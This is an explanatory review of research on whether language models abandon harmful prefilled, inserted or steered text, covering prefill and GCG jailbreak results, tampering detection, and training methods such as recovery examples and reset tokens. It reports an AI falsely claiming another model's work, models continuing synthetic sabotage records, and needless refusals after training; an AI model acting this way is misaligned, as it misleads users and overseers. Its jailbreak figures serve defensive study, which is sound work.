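| None | 16% | 24% | 58% |
| Removed three safety heads | 34% | 38% | 75% |
| Removed three continuation heads | 11% | 20% | 44% |
| Removed three random heads | 16% | 23% | 58% |
| Multiplied three safety heads by 5 | 4% | 16% | 16% |
| Multiplied three continuation heads by 5 | 64% | 63% | 92% |

The results of removing heads are partly circular, because the researchers had sorted the heads by the effect of removing them on these same datasets. The strengthening experiments are more informative, because they showed that a handful of heads could push the same model, given the same opening, strongly towards refusing or continuing. However, multiplying the heads' activity by five is a drastic change. The researchers also didn't test whether the "continuation" heads help the model continue harmless text, so the name may be broader than the evidence supports.

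They also asked whether the safety heads recognise harm or produce the refusal. Using a version of Zhao and colleagues' test, they had each model answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a request was harmful. Llama2-Chat normally said "Yes" to 89% of the AdvBench requests. That share fell to 51.5% when they removed the model's safety heads and rose to 96.2% when they multiplied those heads by five. These heads therefore seem to help Llama2-Chat recognise harm.

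Removing the safety heads from Qwen2.5-7B did not change the share of harmful requests it identified, which stayed at 97.1%, but strengthening them fivefold reduced it to 44.6%. Deng and colleagues conclude that Qwen's safety heads mainly produce refusals, and that strengthening them made the model answer "No" whatever it had recognised. Such a large change could also have damaged its ability to answer the question.

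Qwen2.5 was still the less safe of the two models. When its turn began with the stock phrase, it gave harmful answers to as many as 68% of the requests in one set. It could identify almost every harmful AdvBench request when asked directly, so failing to recognize openly harmful requests is unlikely to be the main reason it complied.

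## Harmful text, foreign text and off-topic text

A model may stop continuing a harmful prefill because the text is harmful, because the words aren't its own, or because the answer has gone off topic. Wang and colleagues published a conversation in which Claude Opus 4.5 had apparently boasted about committing fraud. When the user asked it to carry on, it refused to help with fraud and also wrote that the earlier replies were "not things I would actually say". We can't tell from this one conversation whether the harm alone or the foreign text alone would have led it to refuse.

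### Foreign text without the harm

To run the experiment without harmful content, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 write 1,527 questions about preferences, like the one about indie games and blockbusters. They asked a model each question in seven wordings and kept only the questions on which it chose the same option every time. Then they inserted text into the model's side of the conversation. Some of this text argued for the model's preferred option, and some for the other one.

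The researchers tested whether eight models resisted inserted text and whether they detected it. A model resisted if its final answer moved away from the position in the inserted text. It detected the tampering if it answered "not me" when asked afterwards whether it had written all of its earlier text. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.5 did one without the other when the inserted text opposed its preference.

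| Inserted text | What the model did next | Flagged the text but followed it | Resisted the text without flagging it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that broke off mid-sentence | finished the reasoning and answered | 11% | 25% |
| The first 25 or so words of an answer | finished the answer | 28% | 12% |
| A complete earlier answer | gave a final answer in a new turn | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 resisted 48.6% of the opposing reasoning, and in about half of those cases it didn't flag the text. So a model can abandon harmless words in its own turn. In the second row, which is the closest to C2-Eval, the model mostly finished the answer in the direction it had been given, even in many cases where it later said the words weren't its own. It may have worked that out only when the researchers asked.

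Across all models, kinds of tampering and directions, the correlation between detection and resistance was 0.08, where 1 would mean that they rise together perfectly and 0 that they are unrelated. The true relationship could be stronger, because four of the eight models hardly ever flagged anything and models had to answer the standard question immediately. With the most helpful version of the question, Opus 4.5 flagged 95% of the tampered reasoning, compared with about 35% in the main test.

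There is better evidence that detection and resistance have different causes. The researchers had other models change the style of the inserted text but keep its position and arguments. This rewording multiplied the odds that Opus 4.5 would flag the text by 4.7. For example, if it flagged 10% of the original texts, it would flag about 34% of the reworded ones. Style also affected detection in the other two Claude models, but not in Gemini 3 Flash. But rewording had little consistent effect on whether any of the models resisted.

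Resistance depended on whether the inserted text opposed the model's preference. Opposing text raised the odds of resistance by a factor of 6.5 to 32, depending on the model. Part of this follows from the definition, because a model that ignored the inserted text completely would "resist" all the opposing text and none of the rest. But Opus 4.5 also resisted more often on questions it had answered more consistently beforehand, and it was no better at detecting tampering on those questions. Its resistance seems to depend on how strongly it already preferred a different answer.

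If that holds for harmful requests, a model trained to have a stronger tendency to refuse should turn back more readily. Wang and colleagues came closest to testing this, using 331 questions about power-seeking, deception and everyday morality. On these questions, Opus 4.5 resisted 86.8% of the inserted opposing reasoning. Its accuracy at detecting tampering fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In 493 responses where it resisted, it almost never said that the inserted text wasn't its own. It tended to treat the text as a leading question or its own mistake, as in "No wait, that's overthinking this."

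These results suggest that models abandon objectionable text mainly because of its content. However, some of the increase may come from questions with an obvious right answer, such as whether a trip to a licence office is more pleasant with or without rude staff. None of the questions was a request for harmful help.

Recognising foreign text may still matter when something draws the model's attention to it. Opus 4.5 resisted 17 to 45 percentage points more often when a system prompt warned it that some of its text might be inserted. But the prompt also told the model not to let such text steer it, so the model may simply have followed that instruction.

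### Clues left by the software

Some apparent recognition of foreign text turned out to be a response to formatting. Inspect, the testing software that Wang and colleagues used, had attached tags to messages written by GPT-5.2. People reading the transcripts in Inspect couldn't see the tags, but the models could, and Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence that it hadn't written the messages. In chat logs, it attributed 34% of the transcripts to another author with the tags and 10% without them. In coding tasks, the rate rose from 43% with the tags to 51% without them, but with 47 transcripts in each group, this is a difference of about four transcripts.

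The main experiment may have a similar problem. Outside users can't prefill Opus 4.5's real reasoning trace, so the researchers opened a visible "thinking" block in its answer instead. When Opus explained why it had flagged tampered reasoning, it cited an odd structure 97% of the time, usually meaning the visible block. A model's explanation may not identify the real cause, but the block could account for much of the high detection rate for reasoning.

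Models can also claim text they didn't write. The researchers showed Gemini 2.5 Pro a successful software repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and asked who had done it. Gemini claimed the work and added, "I remember the whole thinking process."

Models rarely mention tampering unless asked about it. Wang and colleagues had 14 models continue conversations, often after replacing one of the assistant's turns, and each model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its continuations. In an earlier post on the same question, *Prefill awareness*, Africa, Souly and colleagues also found models' ability to notice tampering shallow and inconsistent.

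This complicates tests of misconduct. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave models 500 synthetic records in which an AI agent had begun to do something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct about 94% of the time, and the much older Claude 3 Haiku about 58%. The newer model may be better at returning to acceptable behaviour, or at noticing that the record is artificial. When asked, Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the records. The researchers had no examples of serious misconduct by Opus, so they couldn't check how often it would disown those.

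### Why a model is more certain about its own text

A model could react to foreign text without ever reporting it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such a reaction in entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + …)

Each p is the probability of one possible token. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03, the entropy is about 0.13. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.15, the entropy is about 0.42, roughly three times as high.

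Asvin G. and Lindsey report that models with post-training (the stages after pretraining) have three to four times lower entropy on their own text than on foreign text. In one test, five chat models answered the same 20 questions, and each model then read everyone's answers. Every model was least uncertain when reading its own. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B had no such advantage on text from the chat version, so the effect must come from post-training. The effect was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with model size.

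The researchers call this implicit recognition, but a model can be more certain about a text without representing who wrote it. Training may simply have made text like its own answers the most predictable for it.

Part of the effect comes from surprise, which is −ln(p) for a token to which the model had given probability p. A token with a probability of 0.97 has a surprise of only 0.03, and one with a probability of 0.03 has a surprise of 3.5. Asvin G. and Lindsey added single tokens to a fixed text and measured the entropy of the next prediction. The change roughly followed a straight line:

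(new entropy − old entropy) / old entropy ≈ a × (surprise − old entropy) / old entropy + b

When a model draws a token from its own probabilities, the token's surprise equals the old entropy on average, so the first term on the right averages zero. A more surprising token makes the term positive and raises the next entropy. In ordinary web text b was close to zero, but in chat format it was strongly negative, so the model grew more certain unless something unexpected appeared. Entropy rose when the researchers shifted the model's internal activity towards its usual pattern for surprising tokens, so the model's internal signal of surprise affects its uncertainty.

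The same words can be surprising after one question and expected after another. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B either to describe haggis or to think of any food, and started both answers with "Haggis is". The rest of the answer had higher entropy after the open question. The chat model usually settles on a topic before it writes anything, and the given opening conflicted with its choice. This pattern held for all eight subjects they tried, from sport to philosophers. The base model showed the opposite pattern, presumably because naming a food narrowed what could follow.

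The model could also report whether someone had prefilled its answer, but it seems to use a different mechanism to do this. Just before Llama gave its verdict, the researchers replaced what it had stored about the open question with what it would have stored about the haggis question. The stored topic now matched the prefill, and in all five subjects tested the model mostly stopped reporting the prefill. The part of the change that lay in the patterns for surprise and entropy did not affect the verdict. Separate mechanisms could help explain why Wang and colleagues found so little connection between detecting a prefill and resisting it.

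Claude models may make a similar comparison. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey prefilled Claude Opus 4.1's response with an out-of-place word, then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. It was more likely to say the word was intentional if Lindsey had added the matching concept to its internal activity before the word appeared. Adding the concept afterwards didn't have this effect.

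### From surprise to a change of course

None of these studies tested whether surprise makes a refusal more likely, but it plausibly could. A model with safety training gives a harmful opening a low probability, so a harmful prefill is surprising. If that surprise raises the entropy of the model's predictions, the most probable next token loses some of its probability to the alternatives. Suppose that, in the middle of a harmful answer, the model would normally give the obvious next word a probability of 0.98 and "However" 0.005. If surprise reduced the first to 0.90 and raised the second to 0.03, a refusal would be six times as likely to begin at that point.

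However, surprise doesn't determine which alternatives become more likely. The extra probability could just as easily go to other ways of continuing the harmful answer. Refusal would gain it only if training had made refusal one of the likelier alternatives, so the model's existing tendency to refuse again matters more than who wrote the text.

The effect probably doesn't last either. Once the model has read several sentences of a harmful answer, the next few words are fairly predictable whoever wrote them. Lyu and colleagues measured average probabilities of around 0.5 at those positions. Timely corrections decline as prefills grow longer, as we would expect if surprise mattered most at the start. This is only weak support, because the decline has other possible explanations, including shallow safety alignment.

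### When an answer goes off topic

An answer can also go wrong without being harmful. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) pushed answers off topic with activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activity as it writes. They asked 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet, and strengthened an unrelated feature at every token.

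In one case, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while strengthening the model's internal feature for body positions throughout its response. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The second attempt still mentioned an irrelevant law of optics.

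The judge counted a new attempt only if the model explicitly started over. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and its last attempt was better than its first in about half of those, or 3.8% of the total. The four smaller models in the study restarted and improved less than 1% of the time. McKenzie and colleagues chose which layer of Llama-3.3-70B to steer partly because it gave clearer restarts, so another layer might have given a lower figure. Without steering, none of 7,892 trials across the models contained a restart.

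Steering therefore caused the restarts, but the model could have been reacting either to the disturbance in its activity or to the off-topic text it had written. To test the effect of the text alone, the researchers prefilled the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered answers into the same model without steering. It corrected itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those corrections improved the answer, so off-topic text alone can trigger a correction. In comparable runs with steering on, the model corrected itself only 2 to 3% of the time, and about half of those corrections succeeded. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because long off-topic openings come from runs in which the steered model hadn't corrected itself early on.

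After correcting itself, the model has to stay on topic while the steering continues, and its own recent words could be enough to keep it there. McKenzie and colleagues compared three kinds of steered text, using 447 cases in which a restart had improved the answer. Text with no on-topic opening scored 8.7 for relevance, the continuation of a supplied on-topic opening of matching length scored 30.4, and the text the model actually wrote after correcting itself scored 54.5. The supplied opening thus accounts for roughly half of the difference between the lowest and highest scores.

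The researchers suggest that the words of the correction may help more than ordinary on-topic text, or that the act of correcting triggers other internal processes. Selection may also explain some of the remaining half, because the researchers chose these cases for their successful corrections, whereas the continuations from the supplied openings could succeed or fail.

### Features that contribute to restarts

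McKenzie and colleagues next looked for features involved in restarting. They paired the 38 questions with their correct answers and then with shuffled ones, and found 26 features that differed between the two. They set all 26 to zero during steering, and for comparison did the same with random features that were about as active.

| Change to Llama-3.3-70B | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
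| None | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Set the 26 features to zero | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Set random features to zero | 7.9% | 4.2% |

The quality of first attempts barely changed, so the 26 features seem to affect whether the model restarts and not how it begins. Most restarts still happened without them, though. Around half of the features were no more active on shuffled answers than on correct ones, so the 26 can't all be detectors of off-topic text.

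The researchers repeated the test on 20 new questions to check whether the result depended on the original ones. The share of responses that restarted and improved fell from 5.0% to 3.8%, but with about 240 responses in each group, that is a drop from only twelve cases to nine. Removing only some of the 26 features reduced the share slightly more, but those results also involved few cases. The experiment on the original questions is much better evidence.

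McKenzie and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write examples that went off topic, admitted the mistake and then answered the question. They trained the smaller Llama-3.1-8B only on the part from the admission onwards, so that it wouldn't learn to go off topic. With more of these examples in the training data, the model restarted more often under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same.

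The trained model may have learned the phrases without getting better at recovering, or the continued steering may have limited how good any second attempt could be. The researchers tried only one training method and didn't steer the model during training. Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to stop and return to the topic had a similar effect, raising restarts from 7.4% to 31.7% while the success rate stayed about the same. With harmful answers, the corresponding failure would be to write "However, I cannot" and then continue helping.

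### Text the model wrote itself

A model might refuse less often partway through a harmful answer that it wrote itself, because it assigns its own text a higher probability than text from elsewhere. It may also judge its own text more leniently. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models often rate an action as safer or more correct when it appears in their own turn than when a user presents it, and that this bias is strongest for actions the model actually produced.

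Models are less likely to correct a mistake when it appears in their own turn, even if it is foreign text. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) inserted the same mistakes, such as a wrong sum, into either the user's message or the model's answer. Across 14 open models, the rate of reaching the right answer was 64.5% lower on average when the mistake was in the model's answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of that gap, so the models often had the knowledge to correct the mistakes but didn't use it.

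Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected. When the same mistakes appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. Some of the rest were probably mistakes the models couldn't recognise in any context. When researchers insert mistakes, however, they can choose ones that the model would easily notice. Likewise, prefill experiments on harmful requests use openings that a safety-trained model would seldom write and can usually recognise as harmful.

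How well the results apply to openings the model writes itself therefore depends on how improbable those openings were. A forced opening imitates the case where random sampling picks an improbable "Sure" reasonably well, at least for the first few words, because the word is equally improbable either way. When a model hasn't recognised a disguised request as harmful, its own opening is much less improbable, so results from forced openings probably overstate how often it would go on to refuse, unless its own words reveal the harm, as they did for Haiku.

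## Training models to turn back

Standard safety training rarely shows a model a harmful answer that stops partway, so an obvious remedy is to write such answers and train models on them. Researchers have done this in several ways since 2024, and others have tried to get the same behaviour without such examples. Most of these methods work well in tests that begin with a harmful prefill, but results are more mixed for disguised requests.

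### Joining a refusal to a harmful beginning

Qi and colleagues tried the simplest version of this training. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, cut the harmful answer off after k tokens, and attached the refusal directly. Half of the time k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise they drew k at random from 1 to 100. They call the results safety recovery examples. The cuts ignore sentence boundaries, so a step in a set of instructions may break off after a few words and be followed immediately by "I cannot fulfill your request".

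Training minimises the average of

0.2 × [−ln P(refusal | request, first k harmful tokens)] + 0.8 × [−ln P(usual answer | harmless request)]

The harmful tokens appear only to the right of the bar, so the model learns what to write after them without being trained to write them. The second term preserves the model's usefulness by using the model's own earlier answers to harmless instructions as targets, so any change in how the model handles those instructions raises the loss.

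The researchers applied this to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which already had Meta's safety training. The table shows how often attacks on the model produced harmful answers to the 330 test requests.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 10 harmful tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill of 20 harmful tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefill of 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
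| GCG, a computer search for text that forces a compliant opening | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Trying many sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The retrained model's next-token probabilities also differed more from the base model's in the later parts of harmful answers, which is what Qi and colleagues mean by deeper alignment. In a general test of helpfulness, its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the original model. Further training on harmful examples could still make the retrained model unsafe, although in several cases it became less unsafe than the original did.

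A comparison by Lyu and colleagues suggests that the benefit depends on what the training examples contain, not just on extra safety training. They trained Llama2-Chat on the same 256 requests with two kinds of refusal. Training on plain refusals, which begin at the first word, did very little once the model had started to comply, and it still continued harmful prefills of 25 tokens 75.3% of the time. When they put 50 harmful tokens before each refusal, the rate was 3.8%.

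### Ranking early corrections above late ones

Xu and colleagues built a dataset called C2-Syn to teach models to prefer turning back sooner, which recovery examples don't teach. They started with 50,000 harmful requests and a full harmful answer to each. They cut each answer at four punctuation marks, about one, two, three and four fifths of the way through. After each cut they added a phrase such as "However, I cannot provide", and Llama2-Chat wrote the rest. They drew the phrase at random from a list so that a model couldn't satisfy the preference just by learning one phrase. Three people checked 200 of the results and judged 98% of them successful corrections.

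Adding a clean refusal and the full harmful answer makes six answers per request. These form 15 pairs (6 × 5 ÷ 2), so 50,000 requests give 750,000 pairs. The table lists the six answers from best to worst.

| Answer | Pairs in which it is the better one | Pairs in which it is the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Clean refusal | 5 | 0 |
| Correction after one fifth | 4 | 1 |
| Correction after two fifths | 3 | 2 |
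| Correction after three fifths | 2 | 3 |
| Correction after four fifths | 1 | 4 |
| Full harmful answer | 0 | 5 |

Xu and colleagues trained two models on these pairs with direct preference optimisation. Llama2-Chat's C2-Eval score after ten harmful tokens rose from 67% to 91%, and its average over all depths rose from 62% to 83%. Qwen2 7B started at 85% on both measures and gained only four points on the first and one on the second. These scores still count late warnings as corrections. The benchmark and the training data come from the same public dataset, which probably inflates the trained models' scores.

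Jailbreaks are a harder test. Training on C2-Syn cut GCG's success rate against Llama2-Chat from 71% to 39%, but it barely changed the rates of two methods that disguise the request in readable text, which went from 10% to 8% and from 54% to 52%. GCG leaves the harmful request undisguised and mainly forces the model to start complying, the situation C2-Syn prepares it for. This training helps less when a disguise keeps the model from recognising the harm.

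One published answer from the trained Qwen2 reads, "When writing a death threat, Sorry, but I can't assist with that." The model began refusing after a comma, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku usually finished its sentence first. The cuts in C2-Syn fall at punctuation marks, so Qwen2's training probably included examples of this.

### Discarding the harmful beginning

However quickly a model turns back, the user keeps whatever it wrote first. The reset token that Zhang and colleagues introduced in their work on backtracking is meant to solve this. They took requests with one safe and one unsafe answer, and used a safety classifier to find a beginning of the unsafe answer that was already unsafe. The first stage of training minimises

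−ln P(reset, safe answer | request, unsafe beginning) − ln P(safe answer | request)

This stage alone had little effect. The resulting Llama-3-8B model reset in only 0.2% of its responses to 1,033 harmful requests.

The second stage used direct preference optimisation with two kinds of preference pair. The first trains the model to prefer an unsafe beginning followed by a reset and a safe answer over the complete unsafe answer. The second trains it to prefer a safe answer over a safe beginning followed by a reset and an unsafe answer, which should discourage needless resets. After this stage, Llama reset in 49.9% of responses and the smaller Gemma-2-2B in 60.6%.

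Zhang and colleagues compared these models with versions trained on the same data without resets. Resets lowered Llama's rate of unsafe answers from 5.2% to 1.5%, and Gemma's from 10.8% to 6.1%. With a compliant prefill, Llama's rate was 85.0% without resets and 2.6% with them. Resets also made repeated sampling less effective as a jailbreak. When ten responses were sampled for each request, Llama gave at least one unsafe answer to 66% of requests without resets and 16% with them.

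Many of the resets were unnecessary. Llama reset in about half of its responses, although the version without resets was unsafe only about one time in twenty. In one published example, the model refused like the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* ("I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Dave"), reset, and then refused again more politely. On the harmful requests, resets delayed the first word of the final response by an average of one second and reduced useful output by about 12%. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of the delay and lost output without much loss of safety, but making it far less likely doubled the rate of unsafe answers. On ordinary requests, the models almost never reset.

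The software discards the text before the reset only when the response is finished. By then, a service that streams each word to the user would have displayed the harmful beginning. It could delete that text from the screen, as DeepSeek's app did with its answers about Tiananmen Square, but the user might already have read or copied it. The service could hold back the whole response until it is finished, but then every user would have to wait, even for an answer to a harmless question. Holding back only the first few dozen words would shorten the wait but miss later resets.

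### Could this teach a model to begin badly?

If training rewards answers that begin harmfully and then improve, a model might learn to begin harmfully. The supervised methods avoid rewarding the harmful beginning by leaving its tokens out of the loss. It is less clear whether preference training avoids rewarding it, since the better answer in a pair can begin with harmful text.

For a better answer A and a worse answer B, direct preference optimisation minimises

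−ln σ(β × [ln(P(A) / P₀(A)) − ln(P(B) / P₀(B))])

P is the model in training, P₀ is a frozen reference copy, β is a constant and σ(z) is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum with one term for each token. If A and B both begin "Sure, here is a letter", the terms for those words are the same on both sides of the minus sign, so they cancel. Training on this pair therefore directly affects only the probabilities of tokens from the point where the answers diverge.

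All four corrected answers in C2-Syn begin with the same text as the full harmful answer. In the ten pairs without a clean refusal, this shared harmful opening cancels out, so it gets no direct reward. In the other five pairs, the answers differ from the start and the clean refusal always ranks higher. Ranking clean refusals higher is the only thing in the dataset that directly discourages a harmful opening.

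In both kinds of preference pair for backtracking, the two responses start with the same words. Those words cancel out in the training objective, so only the first stage of training directly favours a safe start. The high reset rates could therefore include resets after harmful openings that the model would not otherwise have written, as well as needless resets after safe ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high rates to needless resets, but the published figures don't separate the two cases. Training on later words can also change the opening indirectly, through the shared parameters.

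In reinforcement learning, nothing cancels, because a scoring model rates whole responses. Young's formula for the push on a first word still applies, with a difference in scores replacing the difference in harm. Suppose a model opens with "Sure" 10% of the time and then always turns back. If an immediate refusal scores 1 and a reversal scores 0.7, the push towards refusing immediately is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.027. If both score 1, the push is zero, and training does not discourage opening with "Sure". If the scoring model rated reversals as more helpful than immediate refusals, training would encourage them. The objection is therefore right about reinforcement learning unless the scoring model consistently scores immediate refusals higher.

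### Practising on the worst position

A model trained on recovery examples has practised turning back near the start of a response. Lyu and colleagues had found that harmful text in the middle of a refusal could still derail such a model, so they trained for that too. Their method cuts a refusal at 32 random positions and inserts the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer at each. It then calculates a margin for every position:

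margin = H − R

H is the average log probability per token that the model assigns to the rest of the harmful answer. R is the same average for the most likely of four stock refusal openings. The margin is H minus R. In a made-up example, one position has an H of −0.5 and an R of −2, so its margin is 1.5. Another has an H of −1.2 and an R of −0.7, so its margin is −0.5. The first position has the larger margin, so the model is trained to write the full refusal from there. The search is repeated at every training step, so training always uses the sampled position where the margin is currently largest.

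The table shows how often Llama2-Chat failed to refuse after harmful text of two lengths, with this kind of training and with the other two.

| Training examples | At the start, 25 tokens | At the start, 100 tokens | Inside a refusal, 25 tokens | Inside a refusal, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Refusals after a harmful beginning | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
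| Refusals after the worst insertion | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Training on the worst insertion worked much better against harmful text inside a refusal, but no better against harmful text at the start of a response. Gemma-2-9b-it did worse at the start, with 29.2% against 22.6% after 100 tokens. Training on one part of a response seems to carry over only partly to another. An ordinary user can't insert text in the middle of a model's refusal, so the large improvement applies to the less common situation.

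The protection also weakened as the harmful beginning grew from 25 to 100 tokens, with the failure rate rising from about 4% to 21%. This version of recovery training always used 50 harmful tokens. Training on random lengths, as Qi and colleagues did, might protect better against longer beginnings. Even so, 100 tokens is a short paragraph, and *Any-Depth Alignment* tested harmful beginnings many times longer.

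Lyu and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock refusal phrase within the next 50 tokens, so a model that wrote "I cannot" and then went on helping would count as refusing. McKenzie and colleagues may have found this failure when they trained a small model on self-corrections and it restarted more often without recovering more reliably. Other results suggest that more than the phrasing improved. On a separate benchmark with its own scoring, the success rate of the GCG attack against Llama2-Chat fell from 34.5% to 2.5% after training on the worst insertions.

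### Stronger suppression from ordinary pairs

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained models on ordinary pairs of a safe and an unsafe answer, with no examples of turning back, and changed the order in which the pairs were presented. Three open models, with their original safety training removed, first answered every request. If a model's answer resembled the safe answer more than the unsafe one, the pair counted as easy for that model. Training then ran in three stages from easy to hard, and within each stage the pool of pairs began with the easiest and gradually grew. After each stage, a frozen copy of the current model became the new P₀.

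To see how deep the effect went, the researchers measured the suppression of each token in 200 unsafe answers:

suppression = ln P(token before training) − ln P(token after training)

At positions 20 to 100, the average suppression was 3.3 with ordinary direct preference optimisation and 9.0 with the staged version. A suppression of 3.3 divides a token's probability by about 27, and one of 9.0 divides it by about 8,000. Even the ordinary method therefore changed the probabilities of late tokens considerably, which is hard to reconcile with the strict form of the argument that preference training barely changes them.

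The staged training strengthened suppression overall rather than specifically deepening it. Total suppression over the first 128 positions also roughly tripled, so the early tokens gained about as much as the late ones. Replacing the frozen copy may explain part of this increase, because it lets the model move further from where it started. It doesn't explain all of it, because a method that also replaced the copy but shuffled the pairs within each stage did less well. After a harmful prefill, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers 60.0% of the time with ordinary training, 43.0% with the shuffled stages and 23.5% with the full method.

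Low probabilities for one harmful text don't guarantee a refusal, because the model could continue with different harmful words. The prefill tests are better evidence, and their results were weaker than those from training on recovery examples. Llama-3-8B still gave harmful answers 29.1% of the time, down from 41.6%. The starting models and prefills were different, so the comparison is rough, but training directly on recovery examples seems to be more effective.

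### Needless refusals and lost ability

Training of this kind could make a model refuse harmless requests or answer them less well. Kumar and colleagues tested for both, and their models refused almost none of the harmless questions in XSTest. The models' scores for general knowledge and common sense changed by about three points at most. With backtracking, Llama's score on a ten-point test of conversation rose from 6.68 to 7.12, and Gemma's fell from 5.20 to 4.96. These small losses depend on the mixture of training data. Zhang and colleagues used nine parts ordinary data to one part safety data, because an equal mixture had made the models much less helpful without making them meaningfully safer.

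Xu and colleagues report that general performance fell by less than 1%, but Qwen2's score on the same conversation test dropped from 8.41 to 7.95. Llama2-Chat's score rose from 6.27 to 6.93, so some of these changes may be noise. None of their ten benchmarks directly measures needless refusals. Lyu and colleagues report no results for general performance or needless refusals, which makes their low failure rates harder to judge, since a model that refused everything would score perfectly.

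A model trained to turn back might also abandon a legitimate answer halfway, for instance when the villain in a story begins to make threats. Tests built from short, harmless questions would probably miss this.

### Checking the answer as the model writes it

Developers can also check each answer as the model writes it, without changing the model's weights. In *Think Twice, Generate Once*, Phan, Li and Lei (2025) pause the model every 32 tokens and add a sentence about checking whether the text so far is harmless or harmful. The software then compares the probabilities the model assigns to those two words. If "harmless" is at least as likely, the software removes the added sentence and the model continues. Otherwise, the software either returns to the last point that passed so the model can try again, or substitutes a safe reply.

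On the 330 requests that Qi and colleagues used, a single check reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rate of harmful answers from 77.5% to 11.1%, and checks throughout the response reduced it to 5.9%. The starting rate is surprisingly high for a safety-trained model that gave harmful answers to under 1% of AdvBench requests, so the two tests may have used different set-ups. On the base model, the checks reduced the rate from 89.4% to 5.5%. A model evidently doesn't need safety training to label its own text as harmful when asked, although the software has to act on the label. Scores in mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed.

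More frequent checks caught more harmful answers but took longer. The table shows the results when checks continued to the end of the response.

| Tokens between checks | Harmful answers | Time to write 100 harmless summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 507 seconds |
| 4 | 3.6% | 230 seconds |
| 16 | 4.7% | 155 seconds |
| 64 | 7.3% | 139 seconds |
| 256 | 10.8% | 137 seconds |

To save time, Phan and colleagues trained a small separate network to estimate how many checks a request needs, so that most harmless requests get few or none. Llama was faster and safer with this network than with one check on every response.

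The checks can't catch harm the model doesn't recognise, and they can flag harmless text by mistake. A jailbreak that hid requests in computer code still succeeded against Llama 60.5% of the time with checks throughout the response, down from 96.4%. Such disguises also weakened the internal signal for harm that Chua and colleagues measured, which may be why asking the model helped so little.

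## Reversals in the reasoning before an answer

A reasoning model can also change course in its trace, before the visible answer begins. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, asked a small model for an Italian puzzle whose solution was a way to fool a breathalyser. The model worked through the puzzle and gave a method, though one that would have made a sober person fail the test. After the researchers trained it, the model called the request "a bit concerning" in its trace, began to lean towards helping anyway, then decided that the information could be misused and gave a short refusal.

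If the service hides the trace, the user of such a model receives none of the harmful plan, a protection that a reversal in a visible answer can't offer. The protection is lost when people can read the trace, as anyone running an open model can. The experiments described below all used open models, and most scored only the final answer, so a trace that set out a harmful plan in full would count as a success if a refusal followed it.

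Hiding the trace doesn't stop it from influencing the answer either. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, a study from Meta, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) took the first 200 words of one model's reasoning and made other models continue from there. Five of the models were smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its large reasoning model R1, a process called distillation. The table shows the share of safe answers to 313 harmful requests.

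| Model | Own reasoning | Opening from the 1.5B model | Opening from the 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Qwen 1.5B | 14% | 13% | 51% |
| DeepSeek Qwen 7B | 36% | 21% | 64% |
| DeepSeek Llama 8B | 58% | 45% | 71% |
| DeepSeek Qwen 14B | 68% | 48% | 69% |
| DeepSeek Qwen 32B | 72% | 35% | 74% |
| Qwen3 4B | 95% | 77% | 84% |

The largest model's safety score fell by half when it had to continue the smallest model's reasoning. Continuing safer reasoning raised scores, but less evenly. Peng and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 91.7%, but much of it came from the 1.5B model, whose score more than tripled. The 14B model barely improved. Qwen3 did worse whether it continued the safer or the less safe reasoning, probably because even the safest DeepSeek model reasons less safely than Qwen3 does.

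### Training on another model's flawed reasoning

Meta's remedy, called RECAP, trains models to recover from such openings. For some of the harmful requests in training, the researchers start the trace with unsafe reasoning from a weaker model. For some harmless requests, they start it with reasoning from a model that refuses too much, so the model being trained must also learn to turn back from a refusal. That model writes the rest of the trace and the answer, and the reward depends only on the answer. The training calculation excludes the supplied words, as it does in recovery training for visible answers.

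The model writes a group of continuations for each request, and training compares them with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

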